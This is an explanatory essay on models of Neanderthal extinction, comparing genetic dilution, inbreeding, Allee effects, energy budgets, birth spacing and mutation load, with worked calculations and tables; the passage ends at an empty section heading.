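Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, also give neither population an advantage, but in their model the Neanderthals disappear through interbreeding. Small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal tribes, whose size stays constant, and everyone has children with everyone else. After each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool falls by the newcomers' share of the tribe:

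Neanderthal share = (1 − newcomers' share)^(number of arrivals)

If each arrival brings two newcomers, who make up 2 of the 30 breeding adults, the Neanderthal share falls to 50% after ten arrivals and to 0.5% after 77. At that point, 99% of people carry only modern human copies of any given gene. Amadei and colleagues space the arrivals at least 50 years apart so the newcomers' genes have time to mix into the tribe. The table, calculated from their formula, gives the time needed to reach this 99% level.

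| Newcomers' share at each arrival | Arrivals every 50 years | Every 100 years | Every 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 33,000 years | 66,000 years | 99,000 years |
| 2% | 13,000 years | 26,000 years | 39,000 years |
| 5% | 5,200 years | 10,300 years | 15,500 years |
| 8% | 3,200 years | 6,400 years | 9,500 years |

Amadei and colleagues report that replacement could have taken 10,000 to 30,000 years with newcomers' shares of 0.8–8%. They chose this period to match how long they thought the two populations coexisted, then calculated the shares needed. A short overlap is therefore less of a problem for their model than it seems. Replacement in 5,000 years would require newcomers to make up about 5% of each tribe every 50 years.

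Chance plays almost no part in Amadei and colleagues' dilution model, although they describe it as neutral drift. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, most migrant bands leave no lasting descendants, and one band takes over by chance. In the dilution model, every group of newcomers slightly reduces the Neanderthal share, so no band has to die out and the two populations don't have to compete. The time needed for replacement depends on the newcomers' share of the tribe, not on the number of tribes, so a larger Neanderthal population would require more migrants but not more time.

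If the arrivals stop, the remaining Neanderthal share stays constant, which could explain why people outside Africa still have some Neanderthal DNA. The DNA of late Neanderthals is harder to explain. Halfway through the process, the average member of a Neanderthal tribe would have 93% modern human ancestry. But Amadei and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 2% for a Neanderthal from Vindija, in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago. This is less than in a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains who lived some 80,000 years earlier.

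They reply that mixing was uneven, and that the late individuals we can still identify as Neanderthals came from rare, isolated groups. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues know of no recent modern human ancestor for any of the 16 late Neanderthals from whom we have nuclear DNA. For this reply to be right, all 16 would have to come from these rare groups, and the people of mixed ancestry who made up most of the population would have to be missing from the remains identified as Neanderthal.

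## Were Neanderthals too few to survive on their own?

In Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model, Neanderthals disappear only because modern humans replace them, but a small population can also die out without a rival. If Neanderthals were already dying out, modern humans needed no advantage, because they could have moved into land that was emptying. Specialists surveyed for *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* rated population size above every other factor as a cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

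### Three dangers of small numbers

*Inbreeding depression* is the poorer health and survival of children whose parents are related. Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do no damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. Vaesen and colleagues measure the burden of these variants in *lethal equivalents*, roughly the number of variants in one person's DNA that would each kill a child who inherited two copies. Estimates for living people range from 0.58 to 3.2, which would mean an extra 2–10% risk of early death for the children of first cousins.

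In a closed band, all possible partners are eventually relatives. If 20 adults have children in each generation, after ten generations the average child is almost as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* interprets unusual bones from a Neanderthal group in northern Spain as evidence of inbreeding.

An *Allee effect* is a fall in survival or reproduction when a population becomes small or sparse. In such a population, young adults may take years to find a partner. A band with three hunters may be unable to kill a horse or keep hyenas away from the carcass, and a mother with no relatives to help her may wait longer before having another child. Fewer births shrink the population further, which makes these problems worse.

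Chance is also more dangerous in a small population. If a band raises six children, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all are the same sex. Among 600 children, girls will almost always make up between 45% and 55%. A run of deaths or a few years without births can also ruin a band, but would have little effect on a large population.

### Which danger was enough in the simulations?

Vaesen and colleagues asked whether these dangers could have wiped out the Neanderthals without competition. They gave Neanderthals the same birth and death rates as modern humans, so neither group was better at surviving. The death rates came from a standard life table that closely matches recent hunter-gatherers, and women had a child every three years on average.

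The team built two models. The *matrix model* is a table of yearly survival and birth rates for women of each age. It calculates next year's population from this year's, without randomness. Before the team added any dangers, the model's population grew by 0.8% per year. The *individual-based model* uses VORTEX, a program conservation biologists use to study endangered animals. It follows each person year by year and draws births, deaths and the sex of children at random.

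Populations in the individual-based model started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people. The team ran each set-up ten times for 10,000 simulated years and looked for the weakest effect that caused extinction in at least one run, and the weakest that caused it in all ten.

| Danger, with chance always present | Populations that died out |
|---|---|
| Inbreeding, at the levels estimated for living people | Some that started with 50 people, but none that started with 100 or more |
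| Allee effects | All starting sizes, once women had children about every four years instead of every three |
| Both, tested only for 50, 100 and 500 people | Inbreeding made populations of 50 and 100 easier for Allee effects to end, but made no difference at 500 |

Vaesen and colleagues did not test chance on its own. But in their model, populations of 100 or more survived chance and inbreeding together, so chance alone was not a serious threat to populations of that size.

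The simulated populations started small but could grow to 5,000. Growing at 0.8% per year, a group of 100 would reach that size in about 500 years. The simulations therefore did not test groups that stayed small for thousands of years, and a band confined to 50 people would face a much higher risk of extinction.

### How strong would the Allee effect have to be?

Vaesen and colleagues used this formula for the Allee effect:

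share of women who have a child each year = 33% × N / (N + A)

N is the population size, and A is the strength of the effect. When N equals A, women have half as many children as they would in a large population. A population that started with 1,000 people died out in at least one of ten runs when A was 200, and in all ten when A was 301.

With an A of 301, women in a population of 1,000 have a child every 3.9 years. The interval rises to 4.8 years if the population falls to 500 and to 6.6 years if it falls to 250, so the decline speeds up.

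Intervals between births among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Vaesen and colleagues point out that their simulated populations died out at intervals within this range, and conclude that Allee effects were probably a key cause of the Neanderthals' extinction and perhaps a sufficient one. But if four-year intervals are common among hunter-gatherers who are not dying out, the simulated populations died out because of the death rates that the team combined with those intervals, not because of the intervals alone.

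The Allee effect would also have to be very strong. In the matrix model, a population of 70,000 died out if women had children every 3.84 years. For the Allee effect to cause this, A, the population size at which births fall to half the normal number, would have to be about 19,600. It is hard to see why so many people would have such trouble finding partners or help, unless they lived in very isolated groups. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. The simulations therefore show how large a fall in births would have been fatal, but not that small population size caused such a fall.

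The model may also underestimate the danger because it leaves out deaths. Vaesen and colleagues note that a shortage of hunters or helpers could also have reduced infant survival.

### Could a tiny fall in births have been enough?

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, looked for the smallest change in births or deaths that would have ended the Neanderthals. They simulated southern, northern and eastern populations totalling 35,000 women, with a few young people moving between them each year. Birth and death rates came from hunter-gatherers and great apes and varied randomly from year to year, but on average they kept the population roughly constant.

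The team then lowered the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20 and ran each scenario 10,000 times.

| Fall in the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20 | Runs that ended in extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | Not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,242 years |
| 5% | 75% | 7,134 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,811 years |

Degioanni and colleagues describe the last three scenarios as extinction within 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 years, although the average times are somewhat longer. They also found that a 0.4% fall in infant survival led to extinction in about 10,000 years. For a 5% fall, they report extinction in 20 years, which must be an error because most of the adults would still be alive.

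The 2.7% and the 0.4% are nearly the same change. Women aged 18 to 20 account for about one in seven births in the model, so a 2.7% fall in their birth rate removes about 0.4% of all births. In the published settings for the eastern population, however, the rate falls from 0.17 to 0.1376 births per woman per year, a drop of 19% rather than 2.7%.

"Extinction" here means a fall below 5,000 people, which Degioanni and colleagues treat as a point of no return. But 5,000 is also the lowest estimate of the total Neanderthal population. If that estimate is right, the Neanderthals would have counted as extinct while they still lived across Eurasia. Such a small change is enough partly because of this threshold. The number of women has to fall only to a seventh of its starting value, whereas the replacement-time formula covers the decline almost to the last Neanderthal.

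The more serious problem is that the model has no carrying capacity, so births don't recover when the population falls. If a population can grow by 30% per generation in empty land, the logistic formula predicts that losing 0.4% of births would shrink it by only about 1% before it stabilized. Such a small loss would cause extinction only if the survivors didn't benefit from having more land and food, or if the Allee effect cancelled that benefit.

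Degioanni and colleagues suggest that food shortages could have reduced births among young women, because women with little body fat are less fertile. They name a worsening climate and competition with modern humans as possible causes of the shortages. Their result is therefore compatible with competition, even though their model does not include modern humans.

### Were Neanderthals inbred and isolated?

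DNA can show whether a person's parents were related. A child of related parents inherits some stretches of DNA from the same ancestor through both of them, so the two copies match. Long matching stretches suggest recent inbreeding, because they break up over the generations. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains*, compared how much of each genome consists of matching stretches inherited from related parents.

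| Person | Approximate date | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Man from Denisova Cave, Altai Mountains | 110,000 years ago | 24% |
| Woman from Denisova Cave | 120,000 years ago | 20% |
| Woman from Chagyrskaya Cave, Altai Mountains | 80,000 years ago | 20% |
| Woman from Vindija Cave, Croatia | 50,000 years ago | 14% |
| Three early modern humans | 45,000 to 7,000 years ago | 1–6% |

Massilani and colleagues estimate that the three Altai Neanderthals came from populations of fewer than 50 people, and the Vindija woman from a larger one. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* describes 11 people from Chagyrskaya, including a father and daughter. Long matching stretches made up as much as a third of their genomes.

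Neanderthals in different regions also had little contact. Massilani and colleagues found that eastern and western Neanderthals differed genetically slightly more than the Mbuti of Central Africa and New Guinea highlanders do, who are among the most genetically different living peoples. The Neanderthal populations had been separated for much less time.

But the Altai Neanderthals lived at the eastern edge of the range, tens of thousands of years before the extinction. The best evidence from western Europe close to the extinction is the genome of a woman from Goyet, which Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published in 2026. She had no excess of the long matching stretches of DNA that indicate recent inbreeding. The team also found no close relatives among the late Neanderthals they compared from Belgium and France, and little genetic difference between neighbouring Belgian sites. These groups seem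 to have been larger or better connected than those in the Altai.

Inbreeding could also have harmed the Neanderthals gradually. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* describes a "mutational meltdown", in which genetic disease shrinks a population and the smaller population then becomes even less healthy. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for this by comparing harmful variants in early and late Neanderthals. They found no significant difference on any of three measures, and no fall in genetic diversity. Two of the tests were fairly close to the usual threshold for significance, so they could have missed a modest change, but the results count against a long genetic decline.

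Neanderthals could still have carried a constant burden of harmful variants. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding had made them at least 40% less fit than modern humans. If Neanderthals had therefore had 40% fewer surviving children, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals could have risen from 1:10 to 10,000:1 in under 600 years. The overlap in Europe suggests a much slower replacement, so the real disadvantage was probably smaller.

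The strongest claim that Neanderthals were isolated near the time of their extinction concerns Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin. Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* that Thorin belonged to a lineage that had been isolated for 50,000 years and was related to Neanderthals from Gibraltar. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks objected to headlines about this isolation, writing in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals* that they started from a wrong idea of what genetic variation can reveal.

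Thorin's date is uncertain too. Direct dating gives 53,000 to 48,000 years ago, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that mitochondrial DNA alone suggests more than 100,000 years. If the older date is right, Thorin's DNA looks old because Thorin lived earlier, not because of long isolation. A tooth from Couvin in Belgium has mitochondrial DNA from the same lineage and a similar mismatch between its dates. If both younger dates are right, the lineage may have been widespread in western Europe.

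### Why did they last so long?

Neanderthals lived in Eurasia from about 430,000 to 40,000 years ago. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that their effective population size was only 3,000 to 3,900 about 400,000 years ago and stayed at that level almost until they went extinct. An explanation based on small numbers alone has to account for why they survived for so long and then disappeared just after modern humans arrived.

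If Neanderthals had faced a 10% chance of dying out in every 10,000 years, they would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting 390,000 years. For an even chance, the risk would have to have been below 2% per 10,000 years. But if the risk was that low, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to die out on their own in the same few thousand years in which modern humans settled Europe.

Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a long time until several kinds of bad luck happen together. Good years may make up for a run of deaths, and different regions rarely have their worst years at the same time. This explains how Neanderthals could have lasted so long, but not why they disappeared when they did. To explain the timing, we would have to assume that the risk increased towards the end.

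Mountain gorillas are another reason to doubt that small numbers alone were fatal. *Mountain gorilla genomes reveal the impact of long-term population decline and inbreeding* (Xue, Prado-Martinez and colleagues, 2015) found that eastern gorillas had a population history like that of the Neanderthals, but had survived for thousands of generations at very low numbers, according to The Molecular Ecologist's *Gorillas (genomes) in the mist* (2015). The Sanger Institute's *Mountain gorillas enter the genomic age* (2015) describes mountain gorillas as extensively inbred and at risk of extinction, although their genomes gave more grounds for optimism than expected. Their diversity was already low in the past, as *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century* found only four mitochondrial variants even in historical samples.

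Gorillas may limit inbreeding by leaving the group in which they were born. The Chagyrskaya Neanderthals probably did something similar, since their DNA is best explained by women moving between communities. But gorillas eat plants and don't depend on group hunting, so Allee effects may be weaker for them. Gorillas also happened to survive, and we can't count the small ape populations that died out without leaving a trace.

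### How newcomers could make small groups fatal

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans could have raised the Neanderthals' risk of extinction by settling between their groups, even without competing with them for food. Suppose 20 Neanderthal bands of 50 people live along a river. Each band finds partners in neighbouring bands, so all 1,000 people belong to one connected population. Amadei and colleagues report that such networks typically include 500 to 1,000 people among hunter-gatherers.

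If modern humans take over four territories spaced evenly along the river, 16 bands remain. The Neanderthals have lost only a fifth of their population, but they now live in five separate groups of 150 or 200 people. With an A of 100 in the Allee formula, women had a child every 3.3 years in the connected population, but have one every 4.5 to 5 years in the separate groups. With the death rates Vaesen and colleagues used, the connected population would grow and the separate groups would shrink.

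Separation also prevents neighbours from replacing a band that dies out. If each isolated band has a 10% chance of disappearing every century, about 35 of 100 bands would remain after 1,000 years, and one after about 4,400. In a connected population, young people from nearby bands could have resettled the empty territories.

Neanderthals seem to have recovered from local extinctions in this way before. Massilani and colleagues found that a population from the west replaced the older Neanderthals of the Altai between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago. They detected no mixing between the two, perhaps because the older population had already disappeared. The Neanderthals' later spread across Europe from south-western France is another example. By the time of the last decline, modern humans were present and could settle any land that became empty.

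Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the late Neanderthal population began to fall rapidly about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. The timing fits the idea that newcomers broke up the population, because modern humans had reached Ranis by then. But the estimate uses only mitochondrial DNA, and a decline caused by climate or direct competition would look the same.

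The genome of the woman from Goyet does not fit this explanation well. Estimates of when she lived range from about 46,000 to 42,000 years ago, so modern humans had probably already reached northwestern Europe. If they had cut her group off from its neighbours, inbreeding would have left long matching stretches in the group's DNA within a few generations. Her genome has no excess of them, so any break-up of the population in Belgium must have happened very shortly before she was born, or later.

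## What could have given modern humans more births, fewer deaths or denser settlement?

Any advantage modern humans had over the Neanderthals could have been hard to notice. To replace them in 5,000 years, modern humans needed an advantage of 5.8% per generation if they began with one person for every ten Neanderthals, or 3.5% if they began with ten for every Neanderthal. The table shows how large a difference would produce each advantage if nothing else differed.

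| What differs | Edge of 5.8% per generation | Edge of 3.5% per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Time between births | 34.0 months for modern humans, 36 for Neanderthals | 34.8 months and 36 |
| Children who reach adulthood | 53 in 100 for modern humans, 50 for Neanderthals | 51.8 in 100 and 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 30 for modern humans, 32.3 for Neanderthals | 30 and 31.4 |
| People the same land can support | About 120 modern humans or 100 Neanderthals | About 112 and 100 |

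The last row assumes competition coefficients of 1 and growth of 30% per generation in empty land. Several smaller differences could also have together produced the same advantage.

### Did smaller bodies leave more food for children?

Neanderthals were heavier than modern humans and so needed more food. Froehle and Churchill (2009), in *Energetic Competition Between Neandertals and Anatomically Modern Humans*, estimated the difference from the skeletons of 26 Neanderthals and 39 early modern humans. They first calculated how much energy each person used at rest, based on sex, body mass and the average temperature at the site. For men, the formula was:

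resting energy in kcal per day = 14.7 × body mass in kg − 5.6 × temperature in °C + 735

They then multiplied the result by a physical activity factor, which in cold places was 2.5 for men and 2.2 for women. Neanderthal men weighed 9.1 kg more on average, so at the same cold site they would have needed about 334 kcal more per day (9.1 × 14.7 × 2.5).

Across the sites studied, Neanderthal men needed 200–275 kcal more per day than modern human men, and Neanderthal women needed 100–150 kcal more than modern human women. Froehle and Churchill estimate that a group of four modern human men and four modern human women would have needed 1,500–2,000 fewer kcal per day than the same number of Neanderthals, enough to cover the extra needs of three or four breastfeeding mothers.

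Suppose a woman has a child every three years, with nine months of pregnancy and 27 months of breastfeeding. Froehle and Churchill give maximum energy requirements of 175 kcal per day for pregnancy and 500 for breastfeeding. At those rates, each child requires about 460,000 kcal before it is weaned. A woman who saves 125 kcal per day saves 137,000 kcal in three years, enough for 30% more children.

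But weaned children need food too. If adults supply each child with another 1,500 kcal per day for 12 years, an assumption made only for this example, the total energy needed per child rises to about 7 million kcal. The same saving is then enough for only 2% more children. The next table also shows the result if men pass on everything they save, which brings the saving to about 440 kcal per day for each couple.

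| Whose saving goes to children | Extra children, counting costs until weaning | Extra children, counting 12 more years of food |
|---|---|---|
| Women's only | 30% | 2% |
| Women's and men's | 105% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are more realistic. By those figures, men would have had to pass on about four-fifths of the food they saved to reach an advantage of 5.8% per generation, or a third to reach 3.5%. The example assumes that every child needed the full amount of food, although many died young and needed less, so the true gain could have been larger. It would also have been larger if Neanderthal children needed more food than modern human children, as Froehle and Churchill suggest.

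The calculation assumes that both groups brought home the same amount of food. Neanderthal couples needed roughly 5,800 kcal per day in temperate places and 7,900 in cold ones, so bringing home 6–8% more than modern humans would have cancelled the saving. Their extra muscle may have helped them do that. Scientific American's *Study Suggests Neandertal Lifestyle Necessitated Skilled Foraging* reports research suggesting that Neanderthals would have compared well with modern hunter-gatherers at getting food. Modern humans may also have spent more effort per calorie if they caught more small animals.

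The two samples also come from different times. None of the European modern humans is older than about 31,000 years, so their body mass may not represent that of the people who first met Neanderthals. Froehle and Churchill also assume that both groups were equally active in the same climate. They warn that their absolute figures are imprecise, and quote the archaeologists Kuhn and Stiner, who called such estimates "highly relative, gross and oft-revised". The difference in body mass itself is more certain.

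### Did Neanderthal mothers have children further apart?

Breastfeeding delays ovulation, so mothers who breastfeed often and for longer tend to have children further apart, as *Bone spoons for prehistoric babies* explains. If modern humans weaned their children slightly earlier than Neanderthals did, they could have had more children. Births two months closer together would have been enough for the 5.8% edge, if the extra children survived as well as the others.

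Chemical traces of diet in children's teeth show no clear difference in when Neanderthals and modern humans introduced solid food. The 2026 review *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* gives estimates of about six, seven and nine months for different Neanderthals, compared with a typical age of about six months in modern humans. *Investigating Development in Human Evolution* (2025) traces early weaning back to about 2.6 million years ago, which, if right, means that both populations inherited it.

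These are the ages at which children first ate solid food, but a mother may keep breastfeeding for years afterwards, and birth spacing depends on how long and how often she does. A sample of a few Neanderthal children is also too small to show a two-month difference in the average.

Children's tooth enamel also records periods of illness or hunger, which interrupt its growth and leave defects. *Differences in childhood stress between Neanderthals and early modern humans* (2024) compared these defects. Among modern human children of the Upper Palaeolithic, they were most common around the age of weaning and then became rarer. Among Neanderthal children, they began to increase later and eventually became more common than at any age among the modern human children.

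Later weaning could explain the delay, but hardship among older children would better explain the continued rise. Better child survival is therefore a plausible source of modern humans' advantage. However, a defect forms only if the child survives for a while, so fewer defects could mean either that children were healthier or that more of them died quickly. The Upper Palaeolithic also continued long after the Neanderthals disappeared, and children from its later millennia may have lived very differently from those of the first arrivals.

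### Did modern human adults live longer?

Skeletons give no sign that modern human adults were more likely than Neanderthals to live past 40. *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment* (Trinkaus, 2011) compared how many adults died between the ages of 20 and 40 with how many died later. It found little difference between Neanderthals and two groups of early modern humans, one from the Middle Palaeolithic and one from the earlier Upper Palaeolithic. Only about a quarter of the adults lived into their forties, according to *Short-Lived?* (Moseman, 2011).

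Trinkaus told the news agency AFP that any demographic advantage must therefore have come from higher fertility or lower mortality among the young. This doesn't quite follow, because his method could have missed a difference in adult deaths large enough to matter. If 25% of modern humans who reached 20 also reached 40, and Neanderthals had 2.3 more deaths per 1,000 people each year, as in the first table, then 23.9% of Neanderthals who reached 20 would have reached 40. A study would need more than 20,000 adults from each population to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

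Even two extra deaths per 100 people each year, the difference that best fits Zubrow's fastest result, would only reduce the figure to about 17%. Detecting that drop reliably would take almost 400 adults from each population. Trinkaus also acknowledges biases in the skeletons that survive. Both groups may have left behind old people who could no longer keep up, and their scattered bones would be less likely to survive. His results provide no evidence that modern human adults lived longer, but they can't show that adult death rates were the same.

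Hunting from a distance is one proposed cause of lower adult mortality. Neanderthals probably killed large animals at close range, while modern humans could have thrown or shot light weapons from further away. If a quarter of the population hunted, close-range hunting would have to kill an extra one in 110 hunters each year to cause 2.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people. That rate isn't obviously too high, but if most of those killed were men, births would fall by less than if the same number of deaths were spread across both sexes.

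Better clothing could have reduced deaths from cold at every age. Froehle and Churchill found that modern humans, despite their lighter bodies, lived at an average of about 2°C at cold sites, compared with 6°C for Neanderthals. Roberts and Bricher cite a similar argument, that Neanderthals' bodies were slightly better adapted to cold and that any advantage modern humans had in cold weather was probably cultural.

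However, Churchill (2006), in *Bioenergetic perspectives on Neanderthal thermoregulatory and activity budgets*, points out that the Neanderthals' large chests could have been an adaptation either to cold or to high levels of activity. If they were an adaptation to activity, better clothes would not have made them unnecessary.

A more general problem is that much of the evidence for new technology and foods dates from after the Neanderthals disappeared. Froehle and Churchill collected the dates below.

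| Evidence | Date among modern humans | Evidence from Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|
| Points for projectiles | Possibly 77,000 years ago in Africa, and 50,000–40,000 in the Near East | Possible points in the Châtelperronian |
| Bone awls, for piercing hides | 45,000–40,000 years ago in Europe | Awls in the Châtelperronian |
| Eyed needles | 35,000–30,000 years ago in eastern Europe | None |
| More small mammals and birds | Gradual increase from 36,000–32,000 years ago | Mostly large game |
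| Chemical signs of fish and other aquatic food | 28,000–20,000 years ago | Shellfish, and sea mammals at some sites |

Projectile points and awls are old enough to have helped the first modern humans in Europe, but Neanderthals may have had both if they made the Châtelperronian artifacts. The known needles are too recent to be evidence of what anyone wore 45,000 years ago, although older ones may not have survived.

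### Could the same land support more modern humans?

A wider range of food would have raised the modern humans' carrying capacity. The land had to support about 20% more of them to produce the 5.8% edge, so the small animals, fish and plants that Neanderthals ignored would have had to add substantially to the food supply. The table of dates counts against this explanation for the replacement, and so does the chemistry of the early modern humans at Ranis, who lived mainly on large game. A broader diet explains the growth of later populations better than the success of the first arrivals.

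Smaller bodies would also allow more people to live on the same food. By Froehle and Churchill's estimates, food for 100 Neanderthal adults would feed 105 to 108 modern humans. This doesn't give modern humans an advantage in the Lotka-Volterra equations if each person gets food in proportion to their needs. Each Neanderthal then takes as much food as 1.05 to 1.08 modern humans, so the coefficient for Neanderthal competition against modern humans rises by the same factor as the modern human carrying capacity. A few modern humans entering a valley already full of Neanderthals would not increase in number. Needing less food helps modern humans only if they bring home as much per person as Neanderthals and spend the surplus on children.

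Modern humans could also have benefited from dividing work by sex and age. In 2006 Kuhn and Stiner proposed that Neanderthals lacked the division of labour common among recent hunter-gatherers, in which men mostly hunt large game while women and children collect smaller, more dependable foods. Neanderthal women may have regularly hunted large animals. Dividing the work would have widened the diet and kept women, whose survival affects the number of births more than men's does, away from dangerous prey.

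It is hard to tell from bones who did which job. Froehle and Churchill cite evidence that early modern human men and women had equally sturdy legs, which suggests that both sexes walked long distances. They could still have had separate jobs, since women may have travelled far to gather food or carry loads. But the leg evidence doesn't show the contrast with Neanderthals that the proposal depends on.

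The economists Horan, Bulte and Shogren proposed in 2005 that trade and specialisation gave modern humans the advantage, even if individual Neanderthals were at least as able. Suppose a group has five good hunters, who can each bring in 4,000 kcal in a full day, and five poor ones, who can each bring in 2,000. If everyone spends half the day hunting and half making clothes and tools, the group gets 15,000 kcal. If the good hunters hunt all day and the others make the clothes and tools everyone needs, it gets 20,000 kcal, a third more.

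This advantage is many times larger than replacement requires, but it depends on labour being scarce. If the supply of reindeer limits the population, better-organised hunters only use up the herd faster, unless they spend the time they save on other foods. Trade between groups could also have helped, by letting people in a valley with a bad winter get food from their neighbours. Roberts and Bricher list division of labour and wider trading alliances as possible advantages for modern humans, but don't estimate how many extra births or fewer deaths they would produce. Trade also becomes easier as a population grows, so even good evidence of trade might point to a result of larger numbers rather than their cause.

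### Did Neanderthals carry more harmful mutations?

Genetics provides the largest numerical estimate of a Neanderthal disadvantage. *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression* (Harris and Nielsen, 2016) estimates that Neanderthals had at least 40% lower fitness than modern humans, the figure that Vaesen and colleagues cite. A modern human advantage of 5.8% per generation would require Neanderthals to have only about 5.6% fewer surviving children, a seventh of that reduction.

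Harmful mutations build up in small populations because chance can outweigh natural selection. As a rough rule, selection has little effect on a mutation if its harm is smaller than 1 divided by twice the effective population size. A mutation that reduces the number of surviving children by 0.02% is below the limit for an effective population of 1,000 (0.05%) but well above the limit for one of 10,000 (0.005%). *Functional consequences of archaic introgression and their impact on fitness* puts the Neanderthals' effective population at about a tenth of modern humans'. Neanderthals could therefore have accumulated many mild mutations that selection would have removed from modern humans.

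*Dynamics of Deleterious Mutations and Purifying Selection in Small Population Isolates* (2025) found this pattern in wild populations. More inbred populations carried more mildly harmful variants, even though selection removed most of the severe ones. The study counted variants but did not measure their effects on survival and reproduction.

The 40% figure has the same weakness, because it comes from a simulation rather than from data on Neanderthal families. Harris and Nielsen combined published estimates of Neanderthal inbreeding with estimates of how much harm mutations do. The result depends on whether one copy of a harmful variant does damage or two are needed. Vice reports that the median simulated Neanderthal had a value of 0.63 relative to the median modern human if one copy does half the damage of two, and 0.39 if one copy does none. It calls these values genetic load, but they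 make more sense as relative fitness, which would mean 37% or 61% fewer surviving children.

The estimate also depends on how different mutations combine. In *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, a child of one Neanderthal and one modern human parent inherits about 7,000 slightly harmful variants, each reducing fitness by 0.04%. If the effects multiply, the child's relative fitness is:

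(1 − 0.0004)^7,000 ≈ 0.06

This is a loss of 94%, although enough of these children had descendants for Neanderthal DNA to survive today. If each additional harmful variant does a child little further harm, the total loss could be much smaller. We therefore can't infer from the number of variants how many fewer children Neanderthals raised.

Evidence from the DNA of living people is mixed too. In their *Q&A*, Harris and Nielsen calculated that Neanderthals may once have contributed about 10% of the modern human gene pool, before selection reduced the share to 2–3%. They cited a study of 51 ancient modern humans that seemed to show this decline over tens of thousands of years. But in *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression* (2019), Petr, Pääbo and colleagues found no long-term decline across the genome and traced the earlier result to incorrect assumptions about mixing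 between African and non-African populations.

Petr and colleagues found that selection removed some Neanderthal DNA after the interbreeding, which is compatible with a rapid early loss. However, the effect was strongest in DNA that regulates genes, rather than in the protein-coding DNA on which the simulated fitness values are based. According to *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression*, the Neanderthal share could even have risen over time if most harmful mutations do damage only when a person inherits two copies, because Neanderthal DNA would have protected people from harmful variants in their modern human DNA.

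Comparisons of Neanderthal and modern human genomes don't settle the size of the disadvantage either. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* cites an estimate that one Neanderthal from the Altai had worse overall genetic health than 97% of people today. It also cites a study of genes linked to recessive diseases that found no clear difference between the two populations after counting variants present in one copy as well as two. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found fewer protein-changing variants in Neanderthals than expected without selection, so selection was still removing some of the harmful ones. They also found that the burden of harmful variants did not increase from early to late Neanderthals, but this doesn't test whether Neanderthals were worse off than modern humans.

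A constant burden does fit the timing. Neanderthals could have survived for hundreds of thousands of years with lower fitness than people in Africa, because it would not have mattered until the two populations competed. But the simulation leaves out traits that may have suited Neanderthals to Europe and offset some of the harm.

### Which of these advantages can researchers measure?

Researchers can measure body mass, the age at which children first ate solid food, and the number of probably harmful variants in a genome, but they need a model to estimate how each affected the number of surviving children. Of the three, only body mass, through energy savings, and harmful mutations have estimated effects large enough for replacement within 5,000 years. The energy estimate depends on how people shared food, and the mutation estimate depends on how the effects of mutations combine.

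The benefits of division of labour and trade are mostly inferred from the fact that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, since no one has measured how much either increased the food supply or the number of surviving children. The evidence for projectiles and clothing is somewhat stronger because archaeologists can date the tools, though they can't tell how many lives these saved.

Finding more skeletons is unlikely to reveal modern humans' advantage directly. To detect a difference between 50 and 53 children in 100 reaching adulthood, researchers would need to know the fate of more than 4,000 children from each population. Comparing regions may be more practical. If clothing was decisive, Neanderthals should have disappeared fastest in the coldest places, after allowing for when modern humans arrived. A difference in inherited fitness should have given modern humans an advantage in warm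 places as well.

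## Were numbers a cause in their own right?

In the neutral and small-population models, the Neanderthals disappear even though modern humans have no advantage, so numbers look like an alternative explanation to better food, clothing or genes. In *Not by demography alone*, the philosophers of science Currie and Meneganzin (2022) argue that *demography*, meaning the size, structure and movement of populations, helps to explain the extinction but cannot be a separate rival explanation to climate or competition.

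### The argument that numbers always have a source

Currie and Meneganzin call something a *difference-maker* if changing it would have changed the outcome. Two difference-makers are *separable* if someone with unlimited power over the past could change one and leave the other alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Extinction is a fall in numbers to zero, so "the Neanderthals died out because their population shrank" only restates what happened.
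2. A demographic explanation must therefore name something more specific, such as the birth rate, the size of groups or the arrival of migrants.
3. In any real population, these features come from the environment or from how well its members compete.
4. Nobody could therefore change the demographic feature alone, so it can't be a separate rival to environment or competition in explaining a particular extinction.

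They compare this to the Black Death. Crowding and the growth of towns both helped the plague spread through Europe, but the growth of towns caused the crowding, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent causes.

The conclusion applies only to particular extinctions. Currie and Meneganzin do not object to studying how migration or small numbers affect the risk of extinction in general.

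### Births, migration and group size

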